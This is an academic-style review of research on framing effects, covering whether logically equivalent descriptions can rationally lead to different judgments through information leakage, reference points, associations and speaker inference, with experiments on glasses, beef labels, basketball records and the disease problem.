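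Fisher objects that reading two descriptions together is a different task from reading one. Someone who sees only "made 40% of his shots" may take it to mean at least 40%. When "missed 60%" appears next to it, she may notice that the figures add up to 100 and take both as exact. She then says the descriptions are equivalent, and by the reflection test her earlier ratings were inconsistent. But she based those ratings on what she understood at the time, and Fisher sees no reason why the later interpretation should take precedence over the earlier one.

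Fisher suggests that people may not mention a change in their interpretation because they are unaware of it, so their answers look inconsistent even to themselves. She admits that this is speculative. It would also be too convenient if a defender could explain away any inconsistency by supposing a hidden change of interpretation, but experimenters can check for one by asking people who have seen only one description what they take the number to mean. The objection to the reflection test is weaker for money gambles, where McKenzie and colleagues find it implausible that anybody reads a sure gain as a minimum.

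### What people think of their own inconsistency

Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who saw their own conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled. They still wanted the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. In his 2002 Nobel biography, Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish their minds could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues note that neither text gives any figures.

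In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, separating the two problems in each pair. Afterwards she showed them each pair together and asked whether "the two situations should be treated the same way or differently". In the disease problem, 65% had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% of the students said the versions should be treated differently. So of the 20 or so who changed their answers, at most three could have thought the change was justified.

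The students did not judge every pair of problems to be equivalent. In another pair, they imagined developing tennis elbow and estimated how often they would play over the next six months. In one version, they had paid $300 to join a tennis club. Most gave different estimates for the two versions, and most also said that the payment should make a difference. Economists regard that as a mistake, since the money is gone whether or not they play, but the two versions describe different situations. Frisch therefore calls the disease problem a true framing effect and the tennis problem a pseudo framing effect.

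Her later experiments, published in 1993, gave less one-sided results. According to McKenzie and colleagues, among people who showed the framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other said the versions should be treated the same. So roughly a third to a half of them did not regard the change in their answers as an error.

McKenzie and colleagues have since run three experiments, which also test Slovic and Tversky's 1974 idea that people should accept a rational principle more readily once they understand it better. The researchers therefore gave participants arguments on both sides.

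In the first experiment, participants read about a patient who was deciding whether to have a new treatment. Her doctor could tell her that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart showed that these were the same result. Participants judged whether letting the doctor's wording influence her would be a mistake or in her best interest. Some had first read an argument that the two descriptions contain the same objective information, some had read that speakers tend to use negative wording for results they consider bad, and the rest had read both arguments or neither. Just over half thought the patient should let the wording influence her, and the arguments had no significant effect.

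In the second, participants rated how fatty or lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was labeled "85% lean" and once when it was labeled "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The experimenters then showed the labels side by side and explained that only the wording differed. When allowed to change their ratings, 15% did, mostly to make them match. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to judge the beef differently. After reading arguments for and against this, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

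In the third experiment, participants answered both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. The sure programme was chosen by 71% when the outcomes were described as lives saved and by 55% when they were described as deaths. About 20% of participants showed a framing effect. Those two percentages alone would allow anywhere from 16% to 74% to have changed their answers, so the true figure was close to the minimum, although some people may have made their second answer match their first. The argument against invariance in this experiment was that a person can reasonably see the problem from more than one perspective, since she might aim to guarantee that some people survive or to keep open a chance that everyone does.

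These are the average ratings of how reasonable it is to respond differently to the two descriptions:

| | Participants who had answered differently | Participants who had answered the same |
|---|---|---|
| Beef, before the arguments (11-point scale, midpoint 6) | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Beef, after the arguments | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Disease problem, before the arguments (−3 to 3) | 1.3 | 0.1 |

In the disease problem, the arguments left the ratings virtually unchanged.

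These results are hard to reconcile with Kahneman's claim about what people wish. Participants who had shown a framing effect rated it, on average, as slightly reasonable. But they may have been defending the choices they had just made, and an average near the midpoint could hide a group who thought the effect plainly wrong. The third experiment needs particular caution because McKenzie and colleagues report data only for the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question about the arguments. This restriction makes sense for testing whether understanding leads to acceptance, but it leaves out how nearly half of the participants responded to the disease problem itself. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that different wording of the arguments might have produced different results.

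### Choosing the rule before the case

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people choose rules before they saw any problems. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules for choosing between lotteries. The rules included transitivity and a form of dominance, but not description invariance. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. For example, if a participant had picked A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would choose A over C for her.

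Participants accepted these rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules, such as one that would take C over A, about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each accepted rule next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict unresolved.

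This looks like much stronger support for the rules than McKenzie and colleagues found for invariance, but part of the contrast comes from comparing different measures. In the beef experiment, 15% of all participants changed their ratings, which could be as many as a third of those who had been inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had also committed to a rule in advance, and nobody had argued against it.

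Support also varied between rules. The dominance rule was the most popular of the six, with 90% accepting it, yet participants fixed only 29% of the choices that broke it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found that for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, people revised their choices towards the original rule reliably more often than towards its opposite. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when C is no longer available.

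Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules on 451 people online. They found that 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 71% in the original laboratory data. For the opposite rule, the figures were 7% online and 17% in the laboratory. People still favoured the standard rule, but many can't have thought very hard about what they accepted.

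### Can participants settle whether a norm is right?

In one sense, a person's endorsement supports a norm. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of rational choice, wrote that in reversing one of his preferences he had "corrected an error". When someone understands a rule, accepts it and changes her answer to fit, a critic can call the first answer a mistake by her own standards. This doesn't show that other people should share those standards, and anyone who takes acceptance as proof of a rule has to explain the people who accepted both a rule and its opposite.

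People's rejection of a principle is no more decisive than their acceptance of it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that people regard their violations of expected utility theory as rational and keep them intentionally, in which case the theory may be the wrong standard. But researchers who understand these principles well still disagree about them, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, so we should not expect participants to agree after reading a page of argument. A person can also accept a general rule and make an exception in a particular case without having to give up either.

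Which version of the rule people reject also matters. Participants who thought that the patient should let her doctor's wording influence her may have treated it as a clue to the doctor's opinion. Fisher's final version allows for that, so in that case their answers count only against the version for agents who know everything. The disease problem is harder to interpret, because the argument there was that one person may take different perspectives on the same facts. Someone who accepts that argument might reject even Fisher's final version, or might think that neither programme is better and that she may choose either. An average rating of 0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, from about half of the participants, is too little evidence to decide between these two possibilities, let alone to overturn the principle.

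## How can logically equivalent descriptions convey different information?

In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) explain framing effects by proposing that wording can be a clue to what a speaker knows or thinks. Speakers do not choose at random between logically equivalent descriptions, so a listener can learn something from the choice. Information leakage occurs when this choice conveys relevant information.

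Logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information because a listener also learns which description the speaker used. If 85% of patients survive, then 15% die, and the reverse, so whatever follows from one fact also follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality* (2008), accept this reasoning but point out that it applies only to someone who simply knows the figure, as if an experimenter had planted it in her head. A patient knows the figure because her doctor told her, and "the doctor said that 85% survive" and "the doctor said that 15% die" can each be true without the other.

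### From a doctor's words to a patient's belief

Suppose a patient has to choose between a new treatment and the usual one. Her doctor tells her the five-year figure for the new treatment, but she doesn't know how many people survive on the usual one. If doctors are more likely to say "survive" when the new treatment is better, her doctor's choice of words is evidence about how the two compare.

An example with invented figures shows how strong the evidence could be. In it, 200 new treatments all have a five-year survival rate of 85%, but half are better than the usual treatment for the same disease and half are worse. Doctors say "survive" when describing 80% of the better treatments and 50% of the worse ones.

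| | Doctor says "survive" | Doctor says "die" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than usual | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Worse than usual | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Before the doctor speaks, a patient who knows all this should think it 50% likely that her treatment is better than usual. If the doctor says "survive", her treatment is one of 130, and 80 of those are better than usual, so the probability rises to about 62%. If the doctor says "die", her treatment is one of 70, and 20 of those are better, so the probability falls to about 29%. "Die" changes her belief more than "survive" does because doctors in this example say it less often.

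The general argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let C be some condition relevant to the decision, and let "A" and "B" be the only descriptions the speaker might use. Write P("A" | C) for the probability that the speaker says "A" if C is true. After hearing "A", a listener should multiply her odds on C by

P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C).

If the speaker is more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, this ratio is greater than 1 and hearing "A" raises the odds of C. The speaker must then be less likely to say "B" when C is true, so hearing "B" lowers the odds. Unless the listener was already certain about C, she should be more confident of it after hearing "A" than after hearing "B".

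Two descriptions, "A" and "B", are information equivalent if, for every fact C that matters to the decision, the speaker is equally likely to choose "A" whether C is true or false. This can hold even when the speaker has a strong habit of choosing one of them. If doctors said "survive" for 80% of the better treatments and also for 80% of the worse ones, their choice of word wouldn't help a patient judge which treatments were better.

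Unlike logical equivalence, information equivalence depends on who is speaking and what the listener knows about them. A shopper who knows that a supermarket labels all its beef by the percentage of lean meat can't infer from "80% lean" that this beef is leaner than most. The shopper might be able to infer this if the same label came from a butcher who sometimes writes "20% fat" instead.

Sher and McKenzie therefore propose that description invariance should require identical decisions only when descriptions are information-equivalent. They hold that requiring identical decisions for all logically equivalent descriptions is not a principle of rationality.

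Experimenters usually assign the wordings at random, so the version a participant sees in the laboratory indicates nothing about the treatment. Someone who knew this would have no reason to draw an inference from the wording, but most participants see only one version and don't know how the experimenter chose it. McKenzie and colleagues compare them to people looking at a drawing of two tables whose tops have the same shape on the page but seem to differ because the drawing contains depth cues. Relying on such cues gives the wrong answer about the shapes on the page, though it usually gives the right answer about real tables.

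### What speakers and listeners do

Whether real wordings leak information is an empirical question. In 2003, McKenzie and Nelson proposed an answer, the reference point hypothesis. It holds that speakers tend to describe a thing by whichever property it has more of than before, or more of than usual, and that listeners pick up on this tendency, though not necessarily consciously.

In one of their experiments, people described a four-ounce container with two ounces of liquid in it. They were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had been empty. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, describes the matching experiment on listeners. Participants read that Mary left a glass on her kitchen table and came back to find that its contents had changed. They read how she described the glass now, and chose whether it had been full or empty before. These are the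 percentages who thought it had been full:

| Contents now | Mary describes how full it is | Mary describes how empty it is |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

Every difference except the one in the bottom row was statistically significant. The people who heard "half full" were evenly split, but they may still have inferred something from it. Perhaps they would otherwise have guessed that the glass had been full, since people drink from glasses, and "half full" made them less sure.

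Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated the speaker's task with 200 people in Japan. Participants imagined a 500 ml glass that had contained either nothing or 500 ml, and now contained 250 ml. Of those who read that it had been empty, 40% thought "half full" was the more natural description, compared with 21% of those who read that it had been full. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the choice of description was not a strong clue to what the glass had contained. A listener who started with even odds and heard "half full" from one of these speakers should have been about 66% confident that the glass had been empty (40 out of 61). If she heard "half empty", she should have been about 43% confident that it had been empty (60 out of 139).

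The effect in Japan was about as large as the smallest effect in McKenzie and Nelson's corresponding experiment. Honda and colleagues calculate that the effects in McKenzie and Nelson's experiment were equivalent to gaps ranging from roughly 40% versus 60% to 18% versus 82%.

A possible weakness of such experiments is that the story draws attention to the change. Sher and McKenzie tried to make it less obvious by having people roll a die. Some participants got a die with five black sides and one white side, and others got one with five white sides and one black side. The experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice to land most often on the rarer colour. Each participant rolled the die six times and described the outcome. When it had come up black three times and white three times, 83% of those with one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of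 those with five black sides. A listener who knew these figures, and thought both kinds of die equally likely, should be 70% confident that black was the rarer colour after hearing "black three out of six times", but only 21% confident after hearing "white three out of six times".

Sher and McKenzie also tested listeners without asking them to infer anything. The experimenter gave each participant a full glass of water and an empty one and asked, "just to get things started", for either a half-full or a half-empty cup. Participants poured half the water into the empty glass and could then hand over either one. They handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. The same happened with quarters and three quarters, and follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about. This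 is better evidence of an everyday habit than the story about Mary, where the experimenter practically invites people to search her words for clues.

Speakers don't always know why they choose their words either. When Honda and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, just under half of those whose choice fitted the hypothesis mentioned what the glass had contained before. In another experiment, 150 people estimated how much water was in a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then chose a description for a picture of a glass containing 250 ml. Of those who had seen the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% of those who had seen the nearly full one. Nobody whose choice fitted the hypothesis gave the earlier picture as the reason.

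This result helps the theory in one way, because leakage doesn't require speakers to intend anything. But it also limits how much listeners can learn. The instructions did not connect the earlier picture with the glass people were describing. If a doctor's wording depends partly on the last patient she saw, her current patient can infer less about the treatment from it.

### Comparisons and recommendations

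Speakers' choice of description can leak their attitudes as well as comparisons. In a 1989 experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people playing research supervisors gave a team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. To find out whether that reaction could be reasonable, Sher and McKenzie asked how people would describe such a team. Some participants read about leading scientists who took on very difficult projects, with revolutionary successes and valiant failures. Others read about a thoroughly incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants then filled in the blanks in a sentence to tell a supervisor either how many projects had succeeded or how many had failed. They were much more likely to report successes for the impressive team.

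The reference point hypothesis does not easily explain this, because it was unclear how often either team should be expected to succeed. The brilliant team was more able, but its projects were also harder. Sher and McKenzie suggest that speakers describe a thing by whatever stands out to them about it. A property can stand out because there is more of it than usual or because it is striking. They suspect, for example, that people would describe a football team by its wins if the wins were dramatic and the losses dull. They concede that this broader hypothesis is vaguer, since they have no general theory of what makes something stand out.

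Favourable wording that reflects a speaker's favourable attitude has been called an implicit recommendation. A listener should treat a recommendation differently from a leaked comparison, which gives her a fact about the treatment, such as that it beats the usual one. If she learns only that her doctor likes the treatment, how much that should matter to her depends on whether the doctor is well informed and shares her goals. A salesman's positive wording might reveal only that he hopes to make a sale, and if he describes good and bad products equally positively, it reveals nothing about their quality.

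Default options, which take effect if a person does nothing, are another example of implicit recommendations. In the United States people are not organ donors unless they sign up, whereas in some other countries they are donors unless they opt out. Rates of effective consent are much higher where donation is the default. The effort of opting in or out explains some of the difference, but experimenters still find default effects when they hold that effort constant. Researchers usually count default effects as violations of procedure invariance because people seem to prefer different options depending on how an official asks.

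A default resembles a choice of wording because somebody selected it. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, argue that framing and default effects are therefore both partly social. In 2006, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein asked people whether they would be willing to donate their organs and whether others ought to, and then asked them to imagine setting their state's policy. Those who favoured donation were much more likely to make it the default. Other participants read that policymakers had chosen one default or the other. When the default was donation, they were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donation was a good idea and were donors themselves. Researchers later repeated and extended this work with 602 Americans and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default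 options*.

Wording may also work as a recommendation in the disease problem, though this is less clear. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee that would choose between them. For each outcome, participants could write how many people would "be saved" or how many would "die". Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to prefer either programme. They should be about 63% confident that the speaker prefers the sure programme after hearing it described by lives saved, and about 27% confident after hearing it described by deaths. These figures are close to the invented ones for the doctor.

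But most participants described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die. In the standard disease problem, both programmes are described in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues say that someone would still have to show why describing both options by lives saved is a sign in favour of the sure one in particular, and that to their knowledge nobody has. Sher and McKenzie call their results preliminary, and the case for information leakage is much stronger in attribute framing.

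### Is the extra information part of what the words mean?

If "missed 40% of his shots" partly meant that 40% is a lot to miss, then "made 60% of his shots" would not entail "missed 40% of his shots". The two descriptions would not be logically equivalent, so judging the player differently depending on which one was used would not be a framing effect. Fisher considers several ways this comparison might be part of the meaning.

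If a speaker says that a player missed 40% of his shots, the suggestion that this is a high proportion can't be part of the sentence's fixed meaning, because the speaker can take it back. She can add that 40% was a pretty low proportion without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself if she said that he missed 40% but made 70%.

Some words have a fixed meaning but refer to different things on different occasions. "You" refers to whoever the speaker is addressing. If "miss" similarly meant something like "miss more than the relevant standard", it would have to mean this every time. But someone who says that a player missed a shot because cameras distracted him isn't making such a comparison.

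Perhaps the sentence instead has an unspoken place for a comparison group, to be filled in from context. Some philosophers of language treat "John is tall" this way, since it may mean that he is tall for a 14-year-old or tall for a basketball player. If "missed 40%" worked the same way, the comparison group might be other professional players. But that would not explain why the listener should think that he missed more than they did.

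The comparison also doesn't behave like a presupposition, which is something a speaker takes for granted in using certain words. "Federico regrets missing the shot" and "Federico doesn't regret missing the shot" both presuppose that he missed it. But someone who denies that Federico missed 40% of his shots does not imply that he missed an unusually large share.

Fisher thinks context can sometimes bring the comparison closer to what a speaker says. Suppose someone asks how the coach could have left Federico on the bench, and is told that Federico missed 40% of his shots. The answer makes sense as an explanation only if 40% is a lot. If the question had just been how well Federico shot last season, and 40% was low, the same answer would be true but misleading.

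She concludes that we should keep what sentences mean separate from what people convey by uttering them. Otherwise we could not state the puzzle, which is that listeners respond differently to sentences that attribute the same property to the same player. Her conclusion also fits the fact that the inference is probabilistic. How confident a listener should be that a "half-empty" glass was once full depends on the speakers in an experiment, even though the meaning of "empty" stays the same.

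Strictly speaking, a listener first learns about the speaker's beliefs, and she learns about the glass or the player only if she thinks those beliefs are reliable. Sher and McKenzie's argument requires only a regular pattern in what speakers say. It holds even if speakers don't intend to inform anyone and there is no convention that they ought to choose their words this way.

### From invariance to dynamic coherence

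The revised principle of invariance is hard to apply in practice. Sher and McKenzie suppose that a speaker's choice of words nearly always leaks some information, though it may be trivial or irrelevant. If even the slightest relevant leak exempted a pair of descriptions from the principle, almost any framing effect would be excusable, however large. Fisher's final version of invariance has a similar gap, because it specifies when a person may judge the same thing differently but not by how much.

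McKenzie and colleagues address this by distinguishing static from dynamic coherence. Static coherence requires people to make the same choice whatever the wording, the procedure or the other options on offer. Dynamic coherence requires their preferences to change in step with their beliefs, which experimenters can test by measuring both changes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the patient would rate a treatment 90 out of 100 if she knew it was better than the usual one and 20 if she knew it was worse, and that she weights these ratings by their probabilities. She should then rate the treatment about 63 after hearing "survive" and about 40 after hearing "die". This difference of 23 points is dynamically coherent. If her ratings differ by 50 points, the wording must also have influenced her in some other way. If she gives the same rating both times, she passes the static test but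 fails the dynamic one, because she has ignored information she believes is relevant.

If the wording doesn't change any relevant belief, dynamic coherence requires the same choice under both descriptions, as the old principle did. But matching preferences to beliefs is not enough for rationality. A patient who took "survive" as proof that the treatment never fails might adjust her rating to fit that belief perfectly, and the belief would still be absurd. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also require the change in belief to be reasonable, which is why the evidence about how speakers choose their words matters.

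The same test applies when the information comes from the other options. In a problem devised by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people set salaries for two programmers who would work in an unfamiliar computer language. In one version, candidate A has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in the language, while candidate B has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. People who see only one candidate tend to offer A more than B, but people who see both tend to offer B more. That reversal is statically incoherent, but it could still be dynamically coherent, because someone who sees only B has little idea whether 70 programs is a lot, and also seeing A gives them a reason to think it is.

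Passing the dynamic test would not by itself prove that inference produced a framing effect. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the older explanation that people rate "75% lean" beef more highly than "25% fat" beef because "lean" has more pleasant associations. Such associations could happen to raise a rating by exactly as much as a sound inference would, so experimenters also need to test what happens when they prevent people from making the inference.

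## Does the conveyed information cause the framing effect?

Even if a speaker's wording conveys information and listeners pick it up, that may not be why people rate a treatment more highly when they hear about survival. Levin and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that positive words call up positive associations, which influence people's judgments. *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension* (Fisher 2020) describes how this might work. Someone who reads that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" stores the figure in memory with a pleasant association, which comes back when she recalls the figure to judge the player. Levin and colleagues compared this to priming, in which one stimulus influences people's response to another. A prime is usually peripheral to what people are judging, but here the positive word is part of the description, and Levin and colleagues thought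 this was why the effect is so reliable.

Fisher finds the account underdeveloped. Levin and colleagues suggest that positive associations might direct attention to the player's good attributes, which puzzles her because both wordings give him the same record. Still, a reader could picture either the shots he made or the ones he missed. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) presents evidence that attention and associations both contribute. The framing effect disappeared when the experimenters explicitly shifted participants' attention, but shrank only moderately when they shifted it implicitly.

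Her main objection is that associations can't explain framing effects on judgments that are neither favourable nor unfavourable. People who hear that a glass is "half empty" tend to think it used to be full, and an unpleasant association with emptiness wouldn't lead them to think so. This is good evidence that people draw inferences from wording, but it doesn't show that inference explains why they rate treatments or players differently, because associations could also affect those ratings.

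To separate the two explanations, experimenters can supply the inference without the wording, or keep the wording and make the inference unnecessary or pointless. Each account, taken on its own, makes these predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If inference causes the effect | If associations cause it |
|---|---|---|
| People get the inference without the one-sided wording | The effect still appears | No effect |
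| People already know how the thing compares with others | Smaller effect | Same effect |
| People learn that the speaker had no choice of words | Smaller effect, if they take this into account | Same effect |
| People learn that the speaker wants to mislead them | Smaller effect, if they take this into account | Same effect |

### A player who made 40% of his shots

In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether inference alone could produce the effect. Participants imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and reviewing high-school players' files. They read that one player's performance was "quite unusual" and that he had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots last season.

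In the experiment McKenzie and colleagues describe, one group rated how valuable the player would be to the team, and those who read "made" gave higher ratings than those who read "missed". A second group read the same descriptions but estimated a typical player's record. Those who read "made" tended to guess that typical players did worse than this one, and those who read "missed" tended to guess that typical players did better.

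Each person in a third group then received one estimate from the second group as background information. Suppose somebody who read "made 40%" guessed that a typical player makes 30%. Her partner in the third group would learn that a typical player makes 30% and misses 70%, and that this player made 40% and missed 60%. If somebody who read "missed 60%" guessed that a typical player misses 50%, that person's partner would see the same record next to a better average. Although everyone in the third group saw both the player's percentages, their ratings showed a similar effect, depending on which wording their partners had read.

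Unsurprisingly, a player seems more valuable when other players seem worse. It is more interesting that the two wordings led to estimates far enough apart to reproduce the framing effect. But the second group estimated the average because the experimenters asked them to, and people in the first group may never have thought about it. Readers of the story also learned that the player's record was unusual, which gave them a reason to wonder whether 40% was unusually good or unusually bad, whereas the label on a packet of beef contains no such hint.

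Associations could also have produced the estimates. Perhaps "made" gave people a pleasant impression of the player, which led them to conclude that others must be worse. The third group's ratings would then look the same.

The other experiment in the 2017 paper is harder to explain in this way. Participants judged how valuable a high-school player would be to a team in the NBA, the American professional league. He was described as having either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. People who follow basketball know that this is fairly poor by NBA standards, so they have less need to guess it from the wording. The more participants knew about basketball, the less the wording affected them. The same people also judged a medical treatment described by survival or by deaths. Basketball knowledge made no difference to the effect of that wording, so the experts were not simply more careful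 readers.

As Fisher notes, some of the effect remained among knowledgeable participants. Leong and colleagues suggest that wording can also convey a recommendation, and knowing the average would not cancel that. The words' associations could explain this remaining effect equally well. They might also explain some of the reduction, if people with a firm opinion of a 60% free-throw record are less influenced by a pleasant word.

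### When the speaker had no choice of words

In an experiment in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020), 439 undergraduates rated a player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and others that a computer had chosen it at random, so that it revealed nothing about the player. Ratings were about 0.47 standard deviations higher for "made", and knowing that a computer had chosen the wording didn't significantly change this gap. With about 110 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction, but the effect clearly persisted.

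In two further studies, with 436 and 381 students, participants imagined a friend picking up a package of ground beef with a torn label and describing the beef as "85% lean" or "15% fat". In both studies, some participants saw a label on which only the figure the friend gave was readable. The other participants saw both figures in one study, and only the figure the friend didn't give in the other. A friend who says "15% fat" when the label shows only "85% lean" has gone to some trouble to mention fat, so participants should have taken the remark more seriously. But the position of the tear made no significant difference, while the wording influenced participants in both studies, by about 0.39 and 0.29 standard deviations.

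Inference may still play a part, despite these results. In the first torn-label study, participants rated how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market, which is the inference itself. They still thought it leaner after hearing "lean", even when the friend could not have read out the fat content, so they made the inference after the tear had removed much of its justification. But the results count against the idea that people keep track of why a speaker used one description and not the other.

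In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) got a more mixed result from six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants in total. They studied pairs of descriptions such as "90% chance of winning" and "10% chance of losing", where the positive wording might act as a recommendation to take the risk. When they made the speaker seem less free to choose between descriptions, the framing effect sometimes weakened, particularly in within-subject designs.

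The mixed result matters because wording leaks no information when the speaker has no choice about it. If people fully understood this, and inference were the only cause of the framing effect, the effect would disappear whenever the speaker couldn't choose the wording. Whether the speaker had a choice would make no difference if associations were the only cause.

An effect that weakens only sometimes fits neither extreme. People may be able to allow for a speaker's lack of choice but do so only when something reminds them of it. Participants who have seen both descriptions know there was another way to put it, which could explain why the reduction appeared mostly in within-subject designs. They may also have guessed what the experimenters expected. Some of the inconsistency may also be statistical. The experiments averaged about 200 participants, and detecting that an effect has shrunk takes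 more participants than detecting the effect itself. Within-subject designs usually need fewer because they compare each person's responses with her own.

### Speakers who gain from a wrong guess

Ghasemi and colleagues also varied whether the speaker and listener were collaborating or competing. Competition reduced the framing effect in both within-subject and between-subject designs. The researchers conclude that competition prompts people to draw inferences more readily than a speaker's lack of choice does.

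If associations alone caused the framing effect, we would not expect this result, since "winning" is as pleasant a word from a rival as from a friend. But a listener might at first be influenced by the pleasant word and then deliberately correct for it because she distrusts the speaker. The result is therefore strong evidence that people consider who is speaking, but weaker evidence that the original effect came from inference.

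Leong and McKenzie, in *Friend or Foe?*, studied competition with a game for 73 pairs of students. The speaker in each pair saw two cups on a screen and described one of them, the target, by either how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only this description and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. For 16 rounds, both players earned a point whenever the listener guessed correctly. For the next 16, the listener still earned a point for a correct guess, but the speaker earned one only if the guess was wrong. Leong gives the results:

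| | Cooperating | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" when the target was fuller | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" when the target was emptier | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Listener guessed correctly | 78% | 54% |

When the players competed, speakers stopped giving useful clues and listeners stopped relying on them. The listeners may have worked out that a competitor would hide the answer. But they learned after every round whether they had guessed correctly, and the competitive rounds always came second, so they could also have noticed that the words no longer helped.

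Some listeners in the original game may also have simply matched the word "full" with the answer "fuller". In a follow-up with 49 cooperating pairs, listeners instead guessed whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target. Pairs were then as likely to settle on the opposite code, in which "full" meant that the target was the emptier cup, as on the expected one (40% of rounds each). Averaged over both versions, pairs used the expected code in 53% of rounds and the opposite one in 26%, so the habit is real but weaker than the table suggests.

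The listeners in this game guessed a fact and didn't have to say how much they liked anything. Leong describes a similar game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which people made decisions and another player set the default option. The decision-makers accepted the default 90% of the time when the two players' interests were aligned, and 58% when they weren't.

### Random wording and ordinary habits

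Experimenters assign the wording at random in almost every framing study, so critics can object that it gives participants no information to respond to. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is true in the laboratory, but reply that participants bring habits from ordinary conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist David Funder. An error is a departure from a rational standard in an experimenter's task, while a mistake is a misjudgment with consequences in ordinary life. The same habit can cause errors and prevent mistakes. They mention a man who lost his sight at age three, regained it 40 years later, and does not see the illusion in the drawing of two identical tabletops. He avoids the error because he has trouble interpreting flat images as solid objects, which is a serious handicap when he looks at real tables.

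This is a good reply for participants who don't know how the experimenter chose the wording. But Leong's students had just read that a computer chose it at random. To defend the inference account here, one has to suppose that people infer information from wording out of habit, whatever they know about how it was chosen. Sher and McKenzie had already compared this habit to reading faces. Sue may still look happy to Bob even if he knows that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of her mouth.

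An inference of this kind is hard to distinguish from an association. If "made 40%" sounds like good news to someone who knows that a computer picked the words, she may be drawing a conclusion or just reacting to a pleasant word. The accounts still differ, because on the inference account she is comparing this player with others, so the wording should matter less to people who already know how others play. The basketball experts' results are therefore better evidence for inference than any result from the experiments with computers and torn labels. But even if a habit of inference caused the students' ratings, that doesn't make those ratings reasonable, because the students had been given a reason to ignore the wording and didn't use it.

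### Stable values and changed beliefs

If inference does cause a framing effect, a person can change her rating without changing what she values. Suppose a recruiter rates players by how much better they shoot than average. Let s be a player's shooting percentage and m the percentage she believes is typical. Her rating is

a + k(s − m),

where a is the rating she gives an average player and k is how much each additional percentage point is worth to her. Say that a is 5 and k is 0.1. If "made 40%" leads her to believe that 35% is typical, she rates the player 5.5. If "missed 60%" leads her to believe that 45% is typical, she rates him 4.5. The wording has changed m, which is a belief about other players. Her standards, a and k, are the same in both cases.

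The argument that people construct their preferences is only partly right about an effect like this. The recruiter forms her opinion of this player when she reads his file, but she may have judged players by the same standards for years. Her two ratings are consistent because she has different beliefs when she gives them. Similarly, a patient could always want the treatment with the best chance of survival but change her mind about which treatment that is.

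In Leong and colleagues' experiment, one person made the inference and another rated the player, so the results concern group averages and do not show that any individual is like this recruiter. To test that, an experimenter would have to apply the test of dynamic coherence to one person and check whether her two ratings differ by k times the change in m.

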